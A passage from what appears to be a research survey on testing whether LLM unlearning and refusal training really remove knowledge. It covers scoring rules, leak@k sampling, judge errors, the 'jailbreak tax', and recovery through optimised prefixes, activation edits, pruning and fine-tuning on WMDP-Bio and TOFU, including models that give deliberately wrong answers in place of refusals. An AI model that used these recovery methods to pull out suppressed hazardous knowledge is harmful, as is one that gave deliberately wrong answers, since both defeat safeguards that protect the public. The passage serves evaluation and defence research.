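At 100 tokens, the limit is well above the original Zephyr's 64%, so no plausible score could show that the prefix was too short to encode the answers. At ten tokens, a score of 54% would rule out encoded answers even if the attacker had known every answer. The limits assume that the options contain no clues to the correct answer. WMDP-Bio's options do contain clues, so a short prefix could still exceed the limits by triggering a shortcut that uses them. To rule that out too, a tester would need the never-trained control or questions without such clues.

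## How recovered answers are scored

Even when a prompt supplies no answers, a tester has to decide whether the model's reply counts as a recovery. With the same weights, prompt and question, an answer can count as recovered under one scoring rule and forgotten under another.

### Letter, text and free generation

Multiple-choice questions like those in WMDP-Bio allow at least three rules. Let q be a question, a₁ to a₄ its possible answers, and p the prompt that lists the question with all four options. The usual rule takes the most probable letter:

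argmax P(ℓ | p), for ℓ in {A, B, C, D}

Feng and colleagues compare this with a rule that takes the most probable answer text, given the question without its options:

argmax (1/|a|) · log P(a | q), for a in {a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄}

Here |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by it keeps long answers from losing just because they are long. In free generation, the model writes a reply g, and the score is

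match(g, a*)

where a* is the correct answer and match is 1 or 0. A program might compare the two texts exactly, or a person or another language model might judge whether they agree.

The earlier question asked which part of an animal cell produces most of its ATP, and the right answer is (B) mitochondrion. In an invented example, a model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 5%, 12%, 4% and 3%. The answer counts as correct because B has the highest probability of the four, even though 76% of the probability is on tokens that aren't answers.

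For the text score, suppose "mitochondrion" has two tokens with log-probabilities of −3.0 and −1.0, while "Golgi apparatus" has three, with −5.0, −0.1 and −0.1. The averages are −2.0 and −1.7, so "Golgi apparatus" scores higher and the model gets the question wrong. The model is about three times as likely to write "mitochondrion" as "Golgi apparatus", but "apparatus" is so predictable after "Golgi" that it raises the average. If the model writes "The mitochondria" in free generation, an exact comparison with "mitochondrion" fails, even though a biology teacher would accept the answer.

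### How the format changes the result

Feng and colleagues found a gap of this kind with an optimised prefix. An unlearned model given the prefix scored 53.9% on WMDP-Bio when they took its most probable letter as its answer, but 26.3% when they checked the text of its answers. They conclude that the prefix may improve multiple-choice scores without showing that the information is in the model.

The paper is unclear about which task produced the 26.3% score. The main text describes open-ended generation, where guessing would rarely produce the right answer, so 26.3% would reflect a fair amount of knowledge. A figure caption instead describes a choice between the four answer texts. Guessing would then score 25%, and 26.3% would reflect almost no knowledge. Either way, the low score doesn't invalidate the high one, because a prefix tuned on multiple-choice questions may get around the suppression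 only in prompts that look like them.

The format can also change which unlearning method looks better. For 100 WMDP-Bio questions, Feng and colleagues searched for a short suffix that made the right answer as likely as possible. They counted the search as a success if the suffix was shorter than a threshold that differed between tasks. The table compares success rates with those of the original Zephyr-7B.

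| Task | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right letter beats the other three letters | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| Right letter beats every other token | Much lower | Much lower |
| Model writes out the right answer | Lower | Higher |

NPO is unlikely to have taught the model any biology. The higher success rate on the last task after NPO more likely means that a suffix can steer the NPO model more easily, since the search was given each right answer and could use up to 20 tokens. But the median compression ratio on the same task fell after NPO, as reported earlier, so the two measures give conflicting evidence on whether NPO made the answers harder to extract.

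Fine-tuning attacks have the same problem. After a little more training, unlearned models regained roughly their original letter score, but their text score didn't recover in the same way, particularly after NPO. Recovery also tended to need fewer examples when the training data had the same format as the unlearning data.

Adding an "I don't know" option to a multiple-choice test can change how its scores are interpreted. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) added a fifth choice to WMDP-Bio, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", and selected answers by the probability of their text. The original Zephyr chose the new option 12.4% of the time, the RMU version 62.5% and the NPO version 94.2%. With only four options, the NPO model scored 26%, so a tester might think it was guessing, when it would usually choose the fifth option if it were offered. In free generation, the same model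 wrote placeholders and gibberish, so its score of zero there is little evidence of what it had stored.

### One right answer in many samples

In free generation, a model can also give a different reply each time. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, but most products sample from the probabilities. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that greedy tests miss facts that come out under sampling. They measure the expected score of the best of k replies:

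leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

where Sⱼ is the score of reply j. If each reply scores 1 or 0, this is the chance that at least one of the k is right. To estimate it, they draw n = 200 replies to each question, count the c right ones, and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. Suppose one reply in 200 is right. Then leak@128 is 128/200, or 64%. A model that gets the question wrong 99.5% of the time can therefore look as if it mostly remembers the answer.

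Reisizadeh and colleagues applied this to 400 TOFU questions about 20 authors, using versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They used a separate language model to check whether each reply implied the correct answer. LoUK, BLUR-NPO and RULE are unlearning methods. RULE, which Reisizadeh and colleagues developed, repeatedly samples the model's replies, adds to the forget set any that reveal the answer, and unlearns again.

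| Model | 1 sample | Best of 8 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Never-trained control | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Gradient Difference | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

They conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. But the control, which was never trained on these authors, still answered 62.2% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 tries. Most of NPO's 74.5% could therefore come from guessing. By the formula for R given earlier, NPO retained about 47% of the original model's advantage over the control, and Gradient Difference retained about 81%. LoUK and BLUR-NPO scored below the control, so their results are no evidence that any knowledge survived.

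RULE's score of 4.1% is far below the control's. As in Cong and colleagues' test, this suggests that something is steering the model away from the right answers, or from answering at all.

The paper's printed examples have the same weakness. In one, from a benchmark of news articles, the question is what number replaced 666 on a Polish bus route. The unlearned models all produce the correct answer, 669, within 64 samples, but the never-trained control also produces it. The control also reaches the right figure in the two other printed news examples with many samples, which are about stolen data and job cuts.

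Sampling can even hide a real difference. With greedy decoding, the NPO model answered 19.0% of the TOFU questions correctly and the control answered 8.3%. With sampling, their average scores were 20.5% and 16.8%. The control's score doubled, perhaps because its most likely answer was often wrong and sampling produced other answers, some of them correct.

As with REBEL's repeated attempts, a right answer is stronger evidence of stored knowledge when it is harder to guess. If a model with no knowledge guesses right 1% of the time, it has a 72% chance of doing so at least once in 128 samples, so a single right answer is almost no evidence that the model had stored the fact. If it guesses right one time in a million, that chance is about 0.01%, and a single right answer is strong evidence. The bitcoin address that ChatGPT recited is strong evidence for this reason, while a right answer about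 an author's genre or nationality is usually weak evidence. An attacker also has to know which of the 128 replies to believe.

### Judges, thresholds and guessable answers

Scoring a full sentence is harder than scoring a letter. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the reply and the correct answer, allowing gaps. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, the correct answer is that Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes historical fiction. A model replied that she predominantly writes fantasy and scored 0.8 out of 1, because its sentence matched the correct answer except for the genre. A language model acting as a judge gave the same reply 0.

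Judges make mistakes too, as *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study attacked four unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the 40 questions from TOFU's smallest forget set. It used eight kinds of prompt, including role-play, appeals to authority and sentences to complete, and had another language model rewrite failed prompts, as in REBEL. A judge model fine-tuned on TOFU scored each reply from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

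In the next table, Forget Quality measures how closely a model resembles the never-trained control on the forget set. The best possible score is 1. AltPO is related to NPO but also rewards plausible alternative answers.

| Method | Forget Quality | Attack success rate | Lowest and highest by prompt type |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5–87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0–85.0% |
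| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0–90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0–95.0% |

The comparison figure is 87.5%, for what Gupta and colleagues call the unprotected base model, presumably the model after it had learned all the authors but before unlearning. On these numbers, unlearning barely helped, but it's unclear how much of the success came from the attacks. The "direct" prompts, which do little more than ask the question and request a full factual answer, already succeeded 77.5–82.5% of the time, and Gupta and colleagues don't report the judge's scores for the plain questions.

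They had one person check ten replies without seeing the judge's scores, and the person agreed with the judge's decision on seven. Five of the ten show what went wrong and what went right:

| Correct answer | Model's answer | Judge's score | Counted as recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father a florist, mother a game developer | An architect and a journalist | 0.739 | Yes |
| Writes in the African American genre | Writes about computer programming | 0.213 | Yes |
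| Identifies as LGBTQ+ | The same | 0.190 | No |
| Won the Prix Goncourt | The same | 0.646 | Yes |
| Is male | The same | 0.953 | Yes |

The judge scored a reply naming invented parents higher than one naming a real prize. Moving the threshold wouldn't solve this, since every cut-off disagrees with the human rater on at least two of the ten replies. Gupta and colleagues picked these replies to cover different cases, so the sample can't be used to estimate the judge's overall accuracy. Across all 1,280 attack replies, the judge's scores correlated closely with ROUGE-L (r = 0.924), which Gupta and colleagues treat as support for the judge. The correlation could equally mean that the judge shares ROUGE-L's weakness of rewarding replies that repeat the structure of the correct sentence.

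Even a perfectly accurate judge would count lucky guesses as recovered knowledge. The person checking the replies also marked "male" as a clear leak, though a model with no information could easily say it. The paper's main example has the same problem. SimNPO had a nearly perfect Forget Quality of 0.999, yet when the prompt asked where the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, the model answered Kuwait City, Kuwait, which is easy to guess from his name. The question about his parents' jobs is a much better test, and the same model made up its answer to that one.

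Attacking a control model that was never trained on the forgotten material would have shown how often such guesses succeed. Gupta and colleagues had access to one, because they needed it to calculate Forget Quality, but they report no attack on it in their main results or appendix. We therefore can't say how much of the 72.8–84.3% reflects surviving knowledge.

Some knowledge clearly survived. In one of the checked replies, the NPO model reproduced, word for word, a 27-word sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing. The printed prompt contained none of that sentence's distinctive content, so guessing can't explain the match.

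Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages and asked them without any attack. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. This rate is far lower than for the English attacks, but the scoring had also changed to a ROUGE-L above 0.3. They don't say which language the reference answers were in. If they were in English, a correct reply in Japanese would share almost no words with them. The results fit that explanation fairly well, with leak rates of 10% for German, 5% for Spanish, and zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Gupta and colleagues warn against treating the two rates as equivalent, and they don't report how the model did on the translated questions before unlearning.

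### How accurate jailbroken answers are

In studies of refusal training, many testers score only whether the model answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that early studies often counted a reply as a success if it didn't open with a stock refusal phrase. Judges that look for harmful content are stricter, but they can still accept a reply that is on topic but useless. In *Recoverable but Unused* (2026), a study of requests written in other scripts, only 116 of 548 on-topic replies to harmful requests contained specific harmful content. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) estimates that common GPT-4-based judging overstates attack success by 27% on average.

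Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tested judges on 154 replies from models that had chosen to answer inaccurately instead of refusing. Five existing methods labelled between 57.1% and 95.5% of the replies as successful jailbreaks. Their own method, which looks up each step of an answer on the web, still accepted 42.2%. They didn't confirm that every reply was wrong, so some of these judgements may have been correct. Checking for correctness avoids counting a deliberately wrong answer as recovered knowledge, but it can't show that the knowledge is missing, since a model may know the right answer and withhold it.

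It's hard to grade dangerous answers without being an expert, and usually there is no unrestricted version of the model to compare with. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions about maths and biology, then jailbreaking them. They measured two things:

success = P(model answers)

accuracy = P(answer is right | model answers)

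The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. Under PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, the share of its answers that were right fell by 91%, to about 8%. Other attacks, including a long series of example exchanges, barely reduced its accuracy. How often an attack got an answer was not clearly related to how accurate the answers were.

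The model's weights were the same under each of these prompts, so its low score under PAIR doesn't mean it had lost its ability to do maths. A tax of zero can mislead too, because an attack may get answers to only 20% of questions, and those may be the easiest. The tax also has a ceiling on four-choice questions. The model normally scored 79.2% on the biology questions, and blind guessing would give 25%, so even a prompt that made all its knowledge unusable would produce a tax of only about 68%.

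Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was about the same for larger and smaller Llama models. More recent evidence suggests that more capable Claude models lose less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five biology benchmarks. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort.

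| Model | WMDP-Bio, normal | WMDP-Bio, jailbroken | Hard science questions, normal | Hard science questions, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% | 55.1% | 64.6% | 39.1% |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 82.4% | 83.3% | 68.5% |
| Opus 4.6, thinking | 89.9% | 87.8% | 92.4% | 87.3% |

Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide the question in a cipher, which the weaker models often failed to decode, so a jailbroken score can understate what a model knows. With WMDP-Bio scores corrected for blind guessing, Haiku's jailbroken score understates its knowledge by nearly half, and Opus 4.6's by about 3%.

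Across all the models, jailbreaks lowered scores more on reasoning-heavy questions than on recall questions. The average loss was 21.8% on the hard science questions and 12.0% on WMDP-Bio. In a preliminary test of longer biology tasks, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training used tools and delegated work, and nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues used only harmless questions and assume that the losses would be similar on the dangerous requests the jailbreaks were designed for.

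## Recovery by changing activations or weights, compared with prompts

A prompt test finds only the knowledge that its prompts elicit, however carefully the tester scores the replies. Anyone with a copy of the model can also edit its activations while it runs or change its weights. These methods can reveal knowledge that the prompts missed, although some reintroduce the problem of injected information. Łucki and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing refusal training and two unlearning methods on the same base model with the same questions.

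### Three trained models, six tests

Łucki and colleagues used the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. They trained two more models from Zephyr-7B, one with NPO plus a loss term for the retain set and one with DPO. They had a GPT-4 model write multiple-choice questions from the WMDP papers. In the DPO training, the preferred reply to a hazardous question was one of 80 stock refusals, and the rejected reply was the correct option. For harmless biology questions, they swapped the two. The DPO model was therefore trained to refuse questions on the same subject that the other two models had unlearned.

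The table gives WMDP-Bio scores.

| Test | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Optimised prefix | – | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Activation edit | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Pruning | – | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | – | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

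The logit lens only reads activations. A transformer normally turns its last layer's activation into a score for every token by multiplying it by an output matrix W. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activation hₗ at an earlier layer l:

scoresₗ = W hₗ

The highest-scoring letter then counts as the answer at that layer. In the original Zephyr, correct answers became readable at layer 19 of 32.

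The activation edit uses Arditi and colleagues' projection for removing the refusal direction, but with a separate direction for each layer. Łucki and colleagues ran the original and the trained model on the same hazardous questions, took the difference between their average activations at each layer, and removed that direction while the trained model answered. In earlier work, a single direction for all layers had recovered only 54.2% from RMU.

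Pruning sets chosen weights to zero. A standard score for a weight w is |w · ∂L/∂w|, which estimates how much the loss L would change without it. Łucki and colleagues pruned the weights that mattered for the forget set but not for MMLU. These made up 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model, 2.0% in the NPO model and 2.4% in the DPO model. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which takes little compute because it trains only small matrices added to the existing weights.

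The RMU model was the easiest to reverse, although the DPO model should have been if unlearning went deeper than refusal training. The prefix recovered 70% of the answers lost to RMU, 58% of those lost to DPO and 47% of those lost to NPO. The more invasive tests (the activation edit, pruning and fine-tuning) all gave the same ranking, but three models are too few to show that prompts and these tests generally agree.

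Łucki and colleagues interpret NPO's lower scores as a sign of deep unlearning. General damage to the model could explain some of the difference, because NPO also lowered its MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it by only one point. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, which covers general biology, raised the NPO model to 52.7% and the DPO model to 57.0%, and fine-tuning on a thousand brought all three models back to their original level. A thousand biology texts might also have added new knowledge, so the result with ten is better evidence of the knowledge that remained after unlearning.

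### Where the block sits

RMU blocks the knowledge in early layers of the model. Editing only layers 5, 6 and 7, which RMU had changed, recovered everything, and editing layer 7 alone gave 56.7%. Once the garbled activations were repaired, the later layers produced answers as accurate as before unlearning, and the MMLU score barely changed. The logit lens recovered almost nothing from this model because it reads the activations while they are still garbled. Its score of 31.8% is hardly a recovery, since picking the best of 32 layers can add a couple of points to a score from random guessing.

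The edit restored the original score, so the knowledge behind the ten points that the prefix failed to recover after RMU was suppressed rather than damaged.

That conclusion depends on the edit not having supplied the answers, and its directions came partly from the original model. Łucki and colleagues also built directions from the RMU model alone, by comparing its activations on hazardous questions with those on Wikipedia text or MMLU questions. These edits reached 52.5% and 54.6%, recovering about two-thirds of the lost answers without using the original model. Recovering the last ten points required using the original model. But each direction was an average over many questions, and the edit removed it in the same way from every prompt, so the edit could supply little information about the correct answer to any particular question.

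The DPO model's block seems to come later and to involve more layers. Applying the logit lens to a middle layer gave the correct answer 48.2% of the time (the paper's text gives 56%), but the model's final output was correct only 27.9% of the time. Later layers apparently overrode many correct answers. Editing a single layer of the DPO or NPO model raised its score to 38% at most, so no single layer was responsible for the whole block.

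How well a model's knowledge is blocked can also depend on the prompt format. An early DPO model, trained only on text with the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's, scored 28.7% on questions with those markers and 46.8% without them. By contrast, an unlearned model given one particular prefix scored higher with the markers (51.4%) than without them (31.2%). Łucki and colleagues therefore trained the final DPO and NPO models on a mix of both formats. Even a tester who edits activations has to choose a prompt format, and that choice can determine the result.

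Getting a model to answer is stronger evidence that it retains suppressed knowledge than reading its activations. *Suppression is not Deletion* (2026) tested four ways of stopping code models from using outdated library functions. At every stage of unlearning, linear probes could distinguish the outdated patterns from the current ones as well as they could in the base model. But a model may need to recognise an outdated function to avoid it, and a probe might pick up differences in the text itself. A small amount of fine-tuning made the models write the outdated code again, in two model families and with two libraries. This is stronger evidence than the probe results, though how much stronger depends on whether the fine-tuning examples contained that code.

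### Relearning from separate facts

Ordinary relearning tests fine-tune an unlearned model on some of the forgotten material and measure how fast its score rises. A rapid rise suggests the knowledge was still there. But there is no obvious standard for what counts as rapid, and the longer the training runs, the more of the rise may come from new learning. Some methods also deliberately make a model slow to fine-tune, and on this test that slowness would look like removal of the knowledge.

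Deeb and Roger got around this with their two independent groups of unlearned facts, training on one, T, and testing on the other, V. Because T can't teach V, the tester can train for as long as it takes to break the suppression. They used 628 questions for T and 157 for V, and summarised the result as

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

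The two models get the same extra training, so any benefit from practising the question format should raise both the numerator and the denominator.

They applied this to Llama-3-8B with RMU, Gradient Difference and a method that trains on wrong answers. One set of questions covered the years of twentieth-century events, another came from WMDP with overlapping questions removed, and a third consisted of MMLU questions divided into subjects that share little content. They used plain sentences to unlearn the facts, but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model. When unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%, every recovery rate on these three sets was above 88%.

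The formula doesn't subtract guessing, which makes the recovery rates look somewhat high. For example, if the original model scores 70% after the extra training, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 61.6%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 36.6 points for the unlearned model and 45 for the original. The recovery rate is then 81%, which is still most of the knowledge.

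The results were very different when Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on random birth years for invented names and then unlearned those. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for the other two methods stayed below 35%. Guessing would give 25% accuracy, so almost nothing may have come back. Facts learned in a short fine-tune might be easier to erase than facts from pretraining. TOFU is built on fine-tuned facts, and Deeb and Roger warn that such benchmarks may overestimate how well unlearning works.

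They also checked whether the test could detect knowledge they knew was hidden. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze that half and unlearned some of the birthdays by training the second half. The facts must still have been in the frozen layers. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35%, and training on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The test could still miss knowledge if each fact were hidden in a separate part of the network, because recovering some facts would not help recover the others.

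### What fine-tuning can teach by accident

Independent facts can still share patterns, which is how Feng and colleagues' Phi-1.5 improved on TOFU authors it hadn't been trained on. The recovery rate doesn't fully correct for such patterns. Suppose training on T makes the original Zephyr, which could produce roughly 52% of the WMDP-Bio answers, choose the longest option whenever it can't produce the answer. The longest option is right 46% of the time, so the original model would score 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.46, or 74%. A model with no relevant knowledge would score 46% by always choosing the longest option, so its recovery rate would be 62% even though it had no knowledge to recover.

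Rates above 88% are well beyond that, and some of Deeb and Roger's questions are harder to guess from surface cues. Years all have four digits, so the length of an option doesn't reveal the answer. As a control for the birthday questions, they also took a model that had never seen the invented people and trained it on T. It reached at most 31.2% on V, six points above guessing. For WMDP, the best available control is the set of filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues, which resisted training for so long that a recovery within a few steps is unlikely to be new learning.

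### Relearning from harmless text

Fine-tuning can restore unlearned material even when the new text looks harmless and doesn't contain it. Researchers call this benign relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then trained it on general descriptions of the characters. The model then reproduced the passage. The descriptions didn't contain the passage's wording, so that wording must have survived in the weights.

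Yoon and colleagues argue that recovery depends more on the sentence form of the training text than on its topic, which was the usual explanation. A benchmark had found stronger recovery from more closely related text, but its training sets differed in size, so some models were trained for more steps than others. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every set for the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about the books.

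Their measure in that comparison was ROUGE-L, which also rewards an answer for having the right sentence structure, so part of the rise may have been the return of well-formed sentences. The experiment they designed on TOFU is more convincing. After unlearning ten authors, they asked the model for an author's full name, given details such as place and date of birth, and accepted only the exact name. They compared two kinds of further training:

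| Training set | Same authors? | Same form of question? | Contains the forgotten name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the forgotten authors | Yes | No | Yes |
| Names of different authors | No | Yes | No |

Training on questions about other authors' names consistently restored more of the forgotten names than training on facts about the forgotten authors. In one comparison, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions restored names within a few updates, while the facts restored none. The training can't have injected the names, because the set that worked was the one without the answers. A name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is also very hard to guess.

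Sentence form therefore probably didn't cause false recoveries in this experiment, but it does affect how relearning tests should be interpreted. Unlearning may have taught the model to avoid answering one form of question, which training on that form then reversed. Someone who trained the model only on other facts about the forgotten authors might have concluded that it no longer knew their names. Deeb and Roger's two groups of facts shared a question format, which may partly explain why their test recovered so much.

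Yoon and colleagues suggest rewriting the forget set in many forms before unlearning it, and report that this makes benign relearning much weaker. A model treated this way might have lost the facts, or it might only be suppressing them across more kinds of sentence.

### Whether fine-tuning predicts prompt attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, use "tampering" to mean changes to a model's activations or weights. They asked whether tampering could serve as a stress test for prompts that nobody has invented yet, which a developer can't test directly. They made 64 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by saving eight stages of training for each of eight unlearning methods, and added one existing model. They applied five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering to each and measured WMDP-Bio scores. The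 table shows the version of each model with the best balance between unlearning and general ability.

| Method | Plain question | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
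| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack that most of the team had no access to, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore usually gave an upper estimate of what these prompts could recover.

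The estimate was often far too high to show which models would regain knowledge from a prompt. The Representation Rerouting model regained 40 points after fine-tuning but only two from the best prompt. Milder tampering better predicted how the models would compare, as those that regained more after pruning, small changes to their activations or fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also tended to regain more from prompts. When Che and colleagues predicted the worst-case prompt result from four other attacks, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation with the true result from 0.77 to 0.83.

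The evidence for those correlations is weaker than it would be with 65 independent models, because most of the 65 are successive stages of the same eight training runs, all starting from the same Llama. The prompt attacks were also fairly standard. The best of them raised the ELM model to 38%, whereas Jang and colleagues' Hindi filler raised an ELM version of the same Llama to 54.7%. Fine-tuning had reached 71%, so the Hindi filler result would not have surprised a developer who had used fine-tuning to gauge how much could be recovered.

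Some of the fine-tuning data came from the forget set, so the attacks may have retaught the knowledge. But each attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. On six of the eight methods, a single step with 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points, far faster than models usually learn a subject.

### Fine-tuning away refusals

Researchers knew before most of this work that fine-tuning undoes refusal training. Che and colleagues recount that Xiangyu Qi and others jailbroke GPT-3.5 in 2023 by training it on as few as ten examples. Several groups have since designed safety training to withstand fine-tuning, but they tested their defences with different data and attacks.

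*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, February 2026) tested 21 open models against the same nine attacks, searching over 40 training configurations for each pairing of model and attack. It scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. A configuration counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that condition, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B was one of little practical use, because its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

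Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful requests combined with a jailbreak prompt. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, so adding the prompt helped only slightly. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals. Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test, where training on 64 harmful examples raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score to 0.93.

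Sixty-four examples can't teach a model to answer the wide range of harmful requests in such a test, so most of the content must have come from pretraining. However, the scores don't show that the answers were correct, and Hossain and colleagues studied only refusals, not methods that try to remove knowledge from a model. TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, was the only defence that clearly lowered the worst score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It reduced that score by 0.12, but the model's MMLU-Pro score fell from about 45% to 18% before any attack.

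### Models that resist relearning

A model that regains nothing from fine-tuning may have lost the knowledge for good, but there are less flattering explanations. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, separate some of them by measuring how unlearning changed the model's sensitivity to different texts. For a set of texts C and a weight θᵢ, they calculate

Fᵢ(C) = average over x in C of (∂L(x)/∂θᵢ)²

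where L(x) is the model's loss on text x. A large value means that a small change to that weight would strongly affect predictions on those texts. They compare these values before and after unlearning, once for hazardous text and once for general text, and express the shift as a percentage. Then they fine-tune each model by a fixed amount. The results for Llama-3.1-8B fall into three groups:

| Methods | Shift on hazardous text | Shift on general text | Accuracy regained |
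|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | Up to 0.1% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Gradient ascent, Gradient Difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

Models treated with ATU, RSV or Obliviate regained no accuracy because these methods had barely changed them, and they still answered the hazardous questions. Models treated with gradient ascent or the two methods listed with it regained none because the methods had badly damaged them. Gradient ascent cut accuracy on neighbouring subjects by 57%, slightly more than on the hazardous questions. Someone who looked only at the accuracy regained might have judged all six methods robust. The model treated with RMU regained 27 points, which would look worse by that measure, but RMU had at least suppressed the hazardous material while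 leaving general text mostly unaffected.

The measurement can't show that a fact was removed because, as Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge, a shift in sensitivity could come from erasing the fact or from rerouting around it. It can still rule out the models for which a failed relearning attack is uninformative.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tried to build a model that resists without collapsing. They broke the activations on the forget set into principal components, directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mostly changed the few directions with the most variation, and relearning quickly changed those back. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive that after T steps of relearning, the share of the change undone along direction k is

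1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. By the time relearning has undone 90% of the change along one direction, it will have undone only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the high-variance directions from the unlearning loss, so that training would concentrate on the others. They call this Minor Component Unlearning, or MCU.

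They tested it with Deeb and Roger's separate facts. In the WMDP-Bio results below, MLP Breaking pushes the feed-forward blocks' outputs on hazardous text away from their original values. CIR is an earlier technique that filters high-variance directions out of the weight updates.

| Method | MMLU | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
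| RMU + MCU | 46.5% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The last model stayed close to chance after relearning and lost less than a point on MMLU, so general collapse doesn't explain its resistance. CIR accounts for most of the resistance on this benchmark. MCU alone improved RMU only slightly, and adding MCU to CIR lowered the final score by only 3.3 points, though it helped more on cybersecurity questions.

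Xiao and colleagues' theory leaves open whether the facts are gone. It predicts that relearning fails because its updates barely change the directions that unlearning changed. Relearning would also fail this way if the facts were intact and the changes in those directions only blocked access to them. Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack on the model's representations, but they left for future work jailbreaks that change only the input.

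### When prompt and weight tests disagree

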